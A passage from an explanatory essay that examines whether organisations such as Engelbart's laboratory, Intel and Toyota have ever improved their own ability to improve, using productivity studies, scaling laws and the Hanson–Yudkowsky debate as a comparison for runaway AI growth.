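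Part of the contrast between countries may come from the way statisticians clean the data. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the US manufacturing census data that researchers normally use with the plants' original reports. The spread in productivity was much wider in the original reports. Some of that extra spread is presumably error, but comparing cleaned American data with less thoroughly cleaned data from elsewhere could make American industry look more uniform than it is.

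A weak plant can't close its whole productivity gap with stronger plants by improving its management. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster, Van Reenen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants about practices such as setting targets and monitoring performance. Management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, research and development for a similar share, and information technology for half as much. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) attributed about 30% of productivity differences between countries to management.

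A fifth of Syverson's productivity gap between American plants is a gain of about 14%, and the trial in India produced a gain of 17%. It's reassuring that the two methods give similar results, although the trial compared the same plants with and without help, while the American survey compared different plants that may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Even if a weak American plant matched a strong one on management, research and information technology, and the three effects didn't overlap, its productivity would rise by less than 40%.

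Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants in the same firm. Many companies could therefore improve by copying one of their own plants, but the gains from copying run out once the weaker plants have caught up. The variation measures how far ordinary plants are behind the best, so it can't be used to estimate how much the best could still improve.

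### The gains side by side

| Case and measure | Start | End | Factor gained | Years | Main source of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-17, labour hours per airframe | 142,837 | 15,316 | 9.3 | 2.9 | Boeing's own methods, in a plant partly financed by the government |
| B-17, price | $242,200 | $144,824 | 1.7 | about 3.6 | the same, but also affected by wages, materials and profit |
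| Car plant, defects per car | about 70 | about 10 | 7 | just under 1 | the plant's own methods, with equipment bought beforehand |
| Horndal ironworks, output per worker-hour | 100 | 135 | 1.35 | 15 | probably its own methods, since it had no new investment |
| Indian textile plants, productivity | 100 | 117 | 1.17 | 1 | methods supplied by consultants |

The 100s for Horndal and the Indian plants are index values. The two largest factors measure only labour and defects, and both start from the launch of a new product, when a factory usually performs worst. The rows that come closer to measuring the whole operation's productivity show gains of 17 to 70%. The table omits the Liberty ships because a raw labour figure would make the effects of new equipment and lower quality look like learning.

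The Indian plants improved themselves in the sense that they changed their own routines, but the new practices came from consultants. In terms of the chain reaction, the consultants were a source of fresh neutrons, so we can't tell from the plants' gain whether their own multiplication factor was high or low. Boeing has a stronger claim to have improved itself, though even Boeing had a government guarantee to buy the aircraft.

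Most cases in the table became well known because their gains were large or surprising. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) report that learning gains range from a few percent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes, so the B-17 is close to the top of the known range. They also warn that much apparent learning actually comes from costly investment at the start, such as training and extra engineers.

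Studying only the best cases can greatly exaggerate the typical gain. In a hypothetical group of 100 factories, the typical gain over some period is 50%, and about two thirds of the factories end up between 0.9 and 2.5 times their starting productivity. If the proportional gains follow a bell curve, the best factory will probably have improved about fivefold. Factories that learn too slowly may also close or lose their contracts before they have made enough units to plot a learning curve.

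The short periods in the table could bias it in the other direction. Each row follows one factory or group of factories for at most 15 years. A company that lasts a century may go through many products and keep a little of what it learned from each, so its total gain could easily exceed tenfold. But it would also have bought electric motors, computers and other inventions from outside, which would make it much harder to tell how much of the gain was its own.

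## Does a larger organisation become more capable?

Most organisations that raised their total output far above its starting level did so mainly by hiring more people, as the surveying firm did. How much an extra person adds depends on the kind of work.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Thousands of engineers can design an airliner together because one group can work on the wing while another works on the wiring. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, uses Boeing as the example. Boeing can probably design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone.

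People can't divide the work of playing the board game Go in this way. The article's example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. The company could find the strongest player on its staff, but it probably couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. The date matters because in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind's employees couldn't have beaten him by playing as a committee, but they could divide the work of writing a program that did.

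Arbital also mentions a chess game from 1999, in which the champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months, but the crowd played surprisingly well, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd three years earlier, but Kasparov's opponents were better organised. Four young experts recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a running record of everyone's suggestions and the replies that refuted them, so that people didn't analyse the same moves twice. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Grandmasters and chess programs were also helping the crowd, so we can't tell whether it played better than its best member would have alone.

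Other work is hard to divide because each step depends on the result of the one before. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, a hundred people will finish it about nine times as fast as one person, and no number of people can finish it more than ten times as fast. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes. A company can raise its throughput by hiring, but it can't react faster than the slowest person it has to wait for. Hiring may therefore make each round of self-improvement larger without making the rounds much shorter.

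### The cost of coordination

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so this tenfold increase in staff multiplies the number of pairs by 110.

Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours with each colleague. A team of ten has 310 hours left for other work, a team of 20 has 420, a team of 30 has 330, and a team of 41 has none. Real organisations avoid this by dividing people into smaller teams. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams, the number of pairs who need to meet falls from 4,950 to 495.

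The best-known warning about large teams comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he called the claim an "outrageous oversimplification". Newcomers take time to learn the work, and experienced colleagues have to stop and teach them. This training is temporary, so a project with years still to run might make up the lost time, but everyone will still have more people to coordinate with.

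Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, looked for that lasting loss of output per member in 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The teams ranged from 2 to 1,711 people, and the researchers measured output in eight ways, such as the number of changes and the lines of code. Their results imply that a team twice as large produces 13 to 21% less per member, or 22 to 30% less when the teams compared have similar patterns of collaboration. The 13 to 21% range is probably the better guide to what happens as a project grows, because people in larger teams tend to work on more of their colleagues' code, which is associated with higher output.

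On these estimates, when a team doubles in size, output per member falls by 13 to 21%, but total output still rises by 58 to 74%. If writing code were like finding ideas, λ, the exponent for duplicated effort in the model of research that Ord describes, would be between 0.66 and 0.80.

The averages may also exaggerate the loss. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who had changed the code in the past 42 weeks as a member of the team. But a small core can write up to 90% of a project's code, according to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), while other people contribute once and leave. If large projects attract more of these occasional contributors, average output falls even if the core stays equally productive. Team size explained only 2 to 11% of the variation in output per member, so it is a poor predictor for any particular team.

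*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reaches the opposite conclusion, that total output grows faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a similar finding by Murić and colleagues, who looked only at projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Gote and colleagues suggest that studies like these go wrong because small projects dominate their samples. As a small team grows, its members begin to work on more of each other's code, and the benefit of this can hide the drawbacks of size. This is plausible, but the question isn't settled. Even the software used to extract project records can change a study's conclusion, as it did in one of the three software development studies that Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated with four such tools in *Oops!... I did it again*.

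### What gets lost in a hierarchy

Dividing people into teams means fewer meetings, but information and instructions then have to pass through more people. The economist Oliver Williamson worked out the consequences in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), drawing on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on stories and drawings. In one, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

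*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out the mathematics of Williamson's model, in which each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior intended. In a firm with n levels, the people at the bottom therefore carry out a^(n−1) of what the top intended. If a is 0.9 and there are seven levels, instructions pass down six times, and the people at the bottom carry out about 53% of what the top intended.

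A firm with more levels still produces more. If each manager has s subordinates, another level multiplies the workforce by s and output by a × s. In the following example, a is 0.9, s is 5, and each level earns 50% more than the one below. A production worker who did exactly what top management intended would produce output worth 2.5 times their wage, after other costs.

| Levels | Production workers | Share of intention that survives | Output (in perfectly directed workers) | Profit (in production wages) |
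| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 125 | 73% | 91 | 51 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 410 | 134 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | 1,845 | 152 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 8,304 | −1,557 |

Output rises 4.5-fold with each new level, but at seven levels the average worker's output no longer covers production wages and the cost of managers. Profitability therefore limits the firm's size. An army or a ministry, which doesn't need to make a profit, could keep adding levels and getting more done as long as it was funded.

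The result also depends heavily on a, the share of the intention that survives each transmission. If a is 0.99, about 94% of the intention survives six transmissions. Some evidence suggests that a varies with what managers try to control. In questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments, close supervision of how people worked showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, but control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss.

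Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could stop errors from building up, so that firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Their objection holds for a message passed down a chain, but a chief executive can bypass the chain by visiting the factory or reading its sales records directly.

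They also go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation will eventually become uncontrollable. In their simulation of a manager and a subordinate, control collapsed in eight of ten runs within a hundred rounds of decisions. However, the collapse depends on an assumption they added later, that a slightly worse request for information brings back disproportionately worse information. When they had assumed a proportional relationship, control did not collapse. The simulation shows how control could collapse, but it is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

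History doesn't show a fixed limit on company size either. Canbäck (2002) noted in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy at the time of the research, but Walmart and Amazon now each employ well over a million people.

### Choosing the best idea

Some problems can't be split into parts, but a large organisation can still ask everyone for a solution and use the best one. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea, measured in standard deviations above the average. About one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.

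| Independent ideas | Expected quality of the best |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 7 billion | 6.4 |

If ability is normally distributed, the most able person in a random group of 100 is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Expanding the group to 10,000 raises that figure by only about 1.3, and expanding it to all of humanity raises it by about another 2.5.

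Miles used a simulation of this kind to argue that companies are only slightly superintelligent at such tasks. He gave ideas an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the best of a hundred should average about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. He reported about 125 and 135, which fit a standard deviation of ten or eleven. Either way, returns diminish as the number of ideas grows. He added that a group will never produce an idea that no human could have thought of.

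As he acknowledged, his model overestimates companies, partly because it treats their ideas as independent when colleagues often share training, information and blind spots. If half the variation in quality is common to everyone in the company, the expected best of a hundred ideas falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to 1.8.

The model also assumes that somebody recognises the best idea. Miles pointed to AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. If an employee of a Go-playing company had proposed that move, the company's experts would probably have rejected it. Miles concluded that the judgement of the people in charge limits how good an organisation's strategy can be.

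Let q be the correlation between the judges' ratings of ideas and the ideas' true quality. If both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the chosen idea is q times the figure in the table. With q at 0.5, choosing from a hundred ideas gives an expected quality 1.25 standard deviations above average, and choosing from ten thousand gives 1.9. Raising q to 0.8 with a hundred ideas gives 2.0. A company with mediocre judgement may therefore gain more by learning to judge better than by collecting a hundred times as many ideas.

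Recursive self-improvement in judgement has a limit, because q can't exceed 1. A company can use better judgement to choose its next improvement, including better ways of judging, but if it starts at 0.5, it can at most double the advantage it gets from choosing among a given set of ideas. It can get closer to 1 by testing ideas instead of debating them, though testing a rocket costs far more than testing the wording of an advertisement.

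Whether the returns look slow also depends on the scale used to measure quality, as it did with chess ratings. If each standard deviation of quality makes an idea ten times as valuable, going from a hundred ideas to ten thousand makes the best one about 22 times as valuable. That is less than the hundredfold increase in ideas, but still a large gain. A drug company may reasonably pay for thousands of failures in the hope of one such success.

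### Companies and cities

To find the net effect of size on companies, the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleague Luis Bettencourt bought data on more than 23,000 publicly traded firms. They found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, according to a New York Times article quoted in Isegoria's *A Physicist Turns the City Into an Equation* (2011). West's later book *Scale* plots companies' income and assets against their number of employees. Physics World's *The one scale that rules them all* picks out this graph as one of three that are evidence for his general laws of size.

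These laws have the form Y = Y₀N^β, where N is size, Y is whatever grows with it, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, doubling the size doubles Y. West puts β at about 0.9 for companies, so a company with twice the staff has about 87% more income, which is about 7% less per employee. A company a thousand times as large has about half as much income per employee.

Cities, by contrast, produce more per person as they grow. Physics Today's *An intriguing take on complexity* reports that their economic output, patents and crime all scale with population. West puts the exponent at about 1.15, which means about 11% more per person with each doubling of population. He told the New York Times that the gain was 15%, a looser version of the same rule. Violent crime and traffic also increase.

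The difference between companies and cities matters because of West's theory of growth. The energy an animal needs to maintain itself rises in proportion to its size, but its energy supply rises more slowly, so eventually none is left for growth. If the supply rose faster than size, the animal would grow without limit, according to Physics Today. If the same theory applied to companies, a small difference in the exponent β would greatly change their maximum size. A company whose income started at twice its maintenance costs would stop growing at about a thousand (2^10) times its original size if β were 0.9, but at 16 times if β were 0.75.

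West and colleagues found no ceiling of this kind in later work, which covered 31,553 American companies over nearly 70 years and 3,160 Chinese companies over 24 years. In both countries, sales rise more slowly than assets, with nearly the same exponent. The theory predicts that assets grow as a power of time instead of exponentially. In the growth law, this kind of growth corresponds to r below 1, which sets no ceiling.

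All these exponents come mainly from comparing companies of different sizes, so they may not describe how one company changes as it grows. The mix of industries could account for part of the pattern, because a supermarket chain needs more staff per dollar of profit than a software firm.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter cited the finding on profit per employee as evidence that organisations suffer from "severe diminishing returns" and are very unlike potential AIs. Benthall asked what profit per employee had to do with an organisation's power. Another commenter gave the example of a clever person with a one-person business who hires a delivery driver. If the owner makes $100,000 a year alone and $120,000 after paying the driver, profit per worker falls from $100,000 to $60,000, but the business does more and its owner is richer.

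Benthall was right about this. Falling profit per employee means only that the latest employees add less profit than the average, and they can still add a great deal. Profit is also a poor measure of power, since a company can sacrifice profit by cutting prices to drive out a competitor. With β at 0.9, a company with a thousand times the staff of another still makes 500 times the profit, and it can presumably lobby, sue and outbid on a scale the smaller one can't.

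The finding is a stronger argument against a runaway process. If a company's ability to expand rose with its size to the power of 0.9, then r would be 0.9 and each doubling would take 7% longer than the one before. That rules out an explosion if nothing else changes. But the slowdown would be hard to notice at first, since the doubling time would double only after ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. Benthall also remarked that an AI could face similar diminishing returns.

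### Group intelligence and team size

An organisation might instead become more capable by getting more out of the people it has. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. This general ability was only weakly related to the intelligence of the average member or the most intelligent one, and more closely related to how well the members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

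If so, a company could raise its general ability without hiring cleverer people. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three further studies, published in 2017, and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the data didn't support a single general ability. Woolley and other researchers replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. Their results supported a general ability, and they found that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. The disagreement is unresolved, and we can't learn much about a company of ten thousand from such small groups.

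Research on science suggests that larger teams may do a different kind of work. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on:

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a scientific paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper gave later researchers a new starting point.

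Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small ones more often opened up new directions. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't simply reflect who joins which kind. One weakness of the measure is that a paper with a long reference list is more likely to be cited alongside one of its references, which alone could lower its score.

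An organisation trying to improve itself needs to develop existing ideas as well as start new ones. A large laboratory can also keep its teams small, but it then has to choose which of their new directions to fund, and the people choosing may not recognise the best one.

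## Has any organisation improved its own means of improving?

If a laboratory learned to choose better between its teams' ideas, it would make better choices every time afterwards. This could matter more for a runaway process than getting better at the work itself, because it speeds up later improvements.

In the surveying firm, some staff survey land and others write mapping software that makes surveying quicker. Suppose one programmer finds a faster way to test new versions of the software. From then on the firm's surveying will improve faster, though the discovery doesn't help anyone survey a field today.

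In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, divided an organisation's work into three levels. A is its primary activity, B is its efforts to get better at A, and C is its efforts to get better at improving. Research and new computer systems usually belong to B. Engelbart thought the returns on B start to fall at some point, and he proposed C as a way to get more out of B.

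The economist Sidney Winter made a similar distinction in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities* (2003). "Zero-level" capabilities let a firm make a living in the short term. Dynamic capabilities change these or create new ones, and higher-order capabilities could change the dynamic ones.

| In the surveying firm | Engelbart | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveying land | A | zero-level capability |
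| Writing better mapping software | B | dynamic capability |
| Finding faster ways to develop software | C | higher-order capability |

The two schemes don't match exactly, because Winter counts only settled patterns of activity. A firm that rewrites its software once, in a crisis, has improved itself, but Winter calls this ad hoc problem solving. Rewriting software becomes a dynamic capability only if the firm keeps people, money and procedures in place to do it regularly.

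### Do extra levels make growth compound?

Engelbart argued that a gain in C multiplies the gains in B, which multiply the gains in A. He called the result "a kind of compound return on investment in innovation", but multiplying gains down a chain isn't the same as compounding them.

Suppose an organisation starts with a capacity of 100, and its B activity adds 5 every year. Now add a C activity that raises B's yearly contribution by 1 each year. After t years, capacity is

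100 + 5t + t²/2

The last column of the table shows a different organisation. It has no C activity, but its B activity adds 5% of current capacity each year instead of a fixed 5.

| Years | B only | B and C | B that grows with capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 150 | 200 | 165 |
| 50 | 350 | 1,600 | 1,218 |
| 100 | 600 | 5,600 | 14,841 |

C makes a large difference, but percentage growth still slows eventually. It rises from 5% a year at the start to 7.5% in year 10, then falls to 1.9% by year 100. A further level that steadily improved C would add a term in t³, and another above it would add one in t⁴. Exponential growth would require an endless series of levels, but the last organisation achieves it with one loop.

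The number of levels therefore matters less than whether gains in the ordinary work help the people doing the improving. Those gains might provide money for more programmers, or software that helps write the next version.

### The regress, and what it costs

Collis (1994), in *How Valuable are Organizational Capabilities?*, came to consider higher levels of improvement by asking how a firm stays ahead of its competitors. A firm's capabilities can erode, or a competitor can find a substitute for them. Collis thought the most serious threat was a competitor that had learned how to learn. But a third firm might be better still at improving how it learns, and so on indefinitely. Collis concluded that a capability's value depends on its context, and that researchers will never find the ultimate source of competitive advantage.

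This regress shows only that someone could always add a level, not how many levels any firm has, so it doesn't show how a firm could achieve runaway growth. It also concerns advantage over competitors, which can disappear even while every firm is improving.

Evidence for the higher levels is hard to collect. Hallberg and Felin, in *Untangling Infinite Regress and the Origins of Capability*, point out that researchers often measure a capability by counting how many times a firm has done something, such as buying another company. They compare this to explaining a sprinter's gold medal by the number of finals the sprinter has run. Training or talent may explain both. Similarly, a firm with a long record of improvements may have had good managers all along, and its early improvements may not have caused the later ones.

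Winter objects to the regress because capabilities cost money to build and maintain. Suppose a standing team for redesigning a firm's products costs $300,000 a year, plus $200,000 for each redesign, while a redesign without the team costs $1 million. With the team, each redesign costs $800,000 if the firm needs one every two years, but $1.7 million if it needs one every five years. In the second case, the firm would do better to improvise.

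The savings are smaller one level higher. The firm spends $400,000 a year on redesign if it redesigns every two years. Making the redesign process 20% cheaper would save $80,000 a year, which might not cover the salary of the person who did it. A company with a hundred such teams would save $8 million a year. This suggests that work at higher levels is worth paying for mainly in very large organisations, or when many organisations share the cost. Engelbart thought so too, and recommended C activities especially to governments and industry consortia. He gave the example of competing companies that had worked out quality standards together.

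### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart had tried to put his ideas into practice forty years earlier. His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California received its first funding in 1963, and the Doug Engelbart Institute says the laboratory spent the next fifteen years applying a strategy he called bootstrapping. The staff built a tool, used it in their own work and refined it, so that each tool would help them build the next. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, trace what became of the plan.

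On 9 December 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated their system to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience saw a mouse, word processing, links between documents and live videoconferencing, most of them for the first time. According to the Computer History Museum, the laboratory then had about 30 people and reached 50 at its peak. The staff used their own tools, including the Journal, a permanent, searchable record of the laboratory's memos and messages that gathered more than 30,000 entries in five years.

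The next round of bootstrapping went badly. Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that its users would adopt his system and help to develop it. Many found the system hard to learn and slow over the network, and switched to simpler tools. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in an internal memo that the staff had often seen the network's needs in terms of their own system and had sometimes failed to meet them. Any group that improves its tools mainly by using them itself runs this risk, because the tools come to suit their makers and other people may need something different.

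Engelbart also tried to improve the laboratory as an organisation. In 1972 he divided the staff into four discussion groups and required everyone to attend for at least two hours a week. Some groups considered the experiment a success, while others wanted to stop. The chairman of the committee in charge complained that attempts to evaluate it had reached no conclusions. The laboratory's technical contribution to the network slowed that year, and Bardini and Friedewald suggest that the experiment was partly responsible. But several of the laboratory's most experienced engineers had left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre, PARC, and their departure would explain much of the slowdown.

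By then the money was running out. Engelbart's main sponsor at ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the work, had left in 1969, and the agency had tightened its funding. SRI sold the project to a computer services company in 1977.

### UberTool

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool. It would find a set of tools that helped improve one another, keep the best versions for itself, and improve rapidly until it could "take over the world". Hanson asked when anyone should believe such a plan, and offered Engelbart's laboratory as the closest real example, though Engelbart never claimed his team could go that far.

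Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart understood early what computers could do, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team at the laboratory. Yet the tools didn't seem to make the team radically more productive, "even at the task of improving their tools". He thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see modern software demonstrated.

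PARC's experience offers some support for this. It had plenty of money and had hired several of Engelbart's closest colleagues, but its attempt to build its own version of his system failed. Many of his ideas reached the public only decades later, after many other people had worked on them.

Engelbart's position was closer to Hanson's than the comparison suggests. UberTool would have kept its tools secret, whereas Engelbart wanted many groups to try different approaches and exchange what they learned. But he didn't accept that the work only needed more time and people. He blamed the computer industry for following its existing customers and preferring products that beginners found easy. He compared these products to tricycles, which are easier to ride than bicycles but much slower.

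Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would have failed, but thought the main reason was that Engelbart's gains did too little to produce further gains. Cutting and pasting text makes typing easier, but it doesn't help a writer think of a better argument. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's effort that went into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%.

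The gain would shrink again because most of the technology a firm uses comes from outside. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky concluded that such a firm could keep a small advantage to itself or sell it to everyone, but couldn't get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was the share of the gain that goes into making still better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to this. The distinction is sound, but his percentages were illustrative, not measured. The 1% figure also fits Engelbart's laboratory in the 1960s poorly. The laboratory bought its computers but wrote most of the software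 it was trying to improve, because nobody else had any like it.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations are compatible. If a tool needs thousands of insights, most of them from other people, a small team that works faster speeds up only its own small share. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later discussion of the debate, added that UberTool would spend far too much on productivity and too little on growth, and would be too small to do the necessary research.

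### Intel and its own chips

Intel looks like a better candidate for a loop, because its engineers design new chips on computers that contain its existing ones. One participant in the debate argued that Moore's law was therefore already recursive. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The participants mostly used 18 months, and often meant computing power in general.)

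Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 either having to use computers from 1998 or receiving sealed computers from 2018. If better computers greatly helped them design the next generation, their progress should slow drastically with the old computers and accelerate drastically with the new ones. He guessed that each Moore's Law doubling would take perhaps 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones, instead of 18, but said he didn't know and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

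A former Intel employee, who signed as Jed, wrote in the comments that more computing power led to faster progress. He had spent two years in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes. He said the relationship was probably close to linear, "and the multiplier is not small". Engineers had to simulate both each design and the physics of making it, because a circuit behaves differently when it shrinks. Intel couldn't just replace fast processors with many slow ones, because software that divides such work efficiently was hard to write and harder to change.

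Yudkowsky asked Jed to estimate the effect. Jed thought chip design would speed up almost in proportion to computing power, so with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could design chips hundreds of times faster. He assumed no effect on process development, which determines how small the transistors can be. He called this assumption very conservative because some of that work also used computers, though much of it consisted of physical experiments that computers couldn't speed up.

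A slow step like this prevents the loop from accelerating without limit. Suppose the first generation of chips takes 12 months to design, every generation then needs 12 months of process development, and computing power doubles with each generation. If each doubling halves design time, successive generations take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months. However fast the computers become, no generation can take less than 12 months.

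In practice, Intel didn't get even this much acceleration. Jed wrote that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex, so the harder designs had used up the extra computing power. Intel needed better computers just to keep its pace, and old ones would have slowed it badly. His account therefore contradicts Yudkowsky's guess, but it doesn't support an explosion either.

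Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't realised that the work depended so heavily on physical simulation. Individual processors had almost stopped getting faster, and chips were gaining more processors instead. Another commenter, who was less convinced, argued that if Intel's software could use them all, the company could also speed up by buying more computers, and that if it couldn't, Moore's law should break down. Jed expected Intel to manage most of its existing simulations on many processors, but thought that fundamentally new methods would suffer.

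His estimates are one insider's rough figures, and nobody ran the test. It is also hard to call the loop Intel's own, because the company sells its chips to almost anyone, including the people who write its design software and competing chipmakers. Each improvement speeds up other firms too. By the late 2010s the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had overtaken Intel in making the smallest transistors, so Intel's place in the loop didn't secure it a growing lead.

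### Toyota's routines for improvement

The carmaker Toyota is probably the best-known organisation to have made improvement part of everyone's ordinary work. Steven Spear and Kent Bowen spent four years studying more than 40 plants, some of which used Toyota's methods, for *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (1999). They found that the plants using those methods specified each task in great detail. A worker installing a front seat, for example, follows a fixed sequence with a set time for each step, so anyone can see at once when the worker departs from the sequence or the timing.

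Workers often change these specifications, but they have to treat each change as an experiment, with a prediction and a test, guided by a teacher. In one of Spear and Bowen's examples, a team had greatly reduced the time it took to switch a machine from one product to another, but had missed its goal of five minutes. Hajime Ohba, a senior Toyota manager, asked why, because he wanted the team to question its assumptions and see that the goal hadn't been a real prediction. Toyota also relieved some managers of running production so that they could teach improvement full time, which is C activity in Engelbart's terms.

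Takahiro Fujimoto's *The Evolution of a Manufacturing System at Toyota* (1999) distinguishes three levels of ability, much like those of Engelbart and Winter: making cars well, solving problems through routines, and developing new routines. Fujimoto found that Toyota had planned little of its manufacturing system. After the war it sold too few cars to copy American mass production, so its engineers looked for ways to make many models on the same equipment. They borrowed from Ford, from Toyota's textile business and from the aircraft industry. On his account, Toyota was unusually good at noticing which accidents and improvisations had worked and turning them into routines. The most valuable ability, developing new routines, was therefore the least routine, which fits Winter's point that organisations can change a great deal by ad hoc means.

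The measured gains are large, though not explosive. One of Spear and Bowen's examples is a mattress factory run by Aisin Seiki, a Toyota supplier. Between 1986 and 1997 its output rose from 160 mattresses a day to 550. Productivity doubled over the same period, even as the work became more complicated, with the number of styles rising from 200 to 850. That is productivity growth of about 6.5% a year, three times the rate at the Horndal ironworks.

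The clearest figures for Toyota itself compare it with other carmakers. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported that a Toyota plant needed 16 hours to assemble a car in 1986, while a General Motors plant needed 31. A joint venture in California, which used Toyota's methods and mostly former General Motors workers, needed 19. Differences in the workforce therefore can't explain most of the gap.

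Toyota had taken nearly forty years to build this twofold lead. It had started far behind the Americans, so its total improvement was much larger, but machinery, a growing market and methods developed elsewhere helped it catch up. If Toyota's ability to improve had been growing faster than its competitors', its lead should have kept widening. But Chrysler drew level in the 2008 edition of the Harbour Report, an annual survey of North American car plants, with both companies at about 30 hours per vehicle. (These figures are higher because they include making engines and other major parts.) Competitors had copied much of what could be copied, although Chrysler's bankruptcy filing the next year showed that matching Toyota's labour hours did not mean matching its overall performance.

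### What the cases imply about the multiplication factor

Nobody measured how much faster Engelbart's staff built tools with their own tools, so the multiplication factor k for the laboratory is unknown. It was probably far below 1. Suppose a 10% improvement in all the laboratory's tools would have led to a further 1% improvement in the tools it made itself. If it made half of its tools, the overall gain would be 0.5%, and k would be 0.05. For k to reach 1, the original 10% would have needed to produce a 20% improvement in that half. This is hard to believe of tools that mostly helped people write, file and find documents. But the loss of funding and staff ended the experiment early, so it can't show how high k might have become with a larger team.

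For Intel, k looks higher. If Jed was right, each improvement in computing power did much to make the next one possible. But successive doublings don't mean that k was 1 or more, because k measures only the part of each gain caused by earlier gains. Equipment suppliers, growing sales and research staff also contributed, and the researchers' contribution alone was large. And because the loop runs through the whole computer industry, k within Intel alone may still have been low.

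Toyota's steady improvement is compatible with almost any k below 1, since a constant supply of new ideas would be enough to sustain it. The mattress factory's 6.5% a year could come entirely from new ideas, with k at 0, or half from new ideas and half from the after-effects of earlier gains, with k at 0.5. To tell these apart, a plant would have to stop looking for new improvements for a while and record how much more it gained from the old ones. If k were above 1, its yearly gains should grow even with the same number of people working on them, and neither Fujimoto nor Spear and Bowen reported such growth.

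## Is a shortage of resources the reason no organisation has run away?

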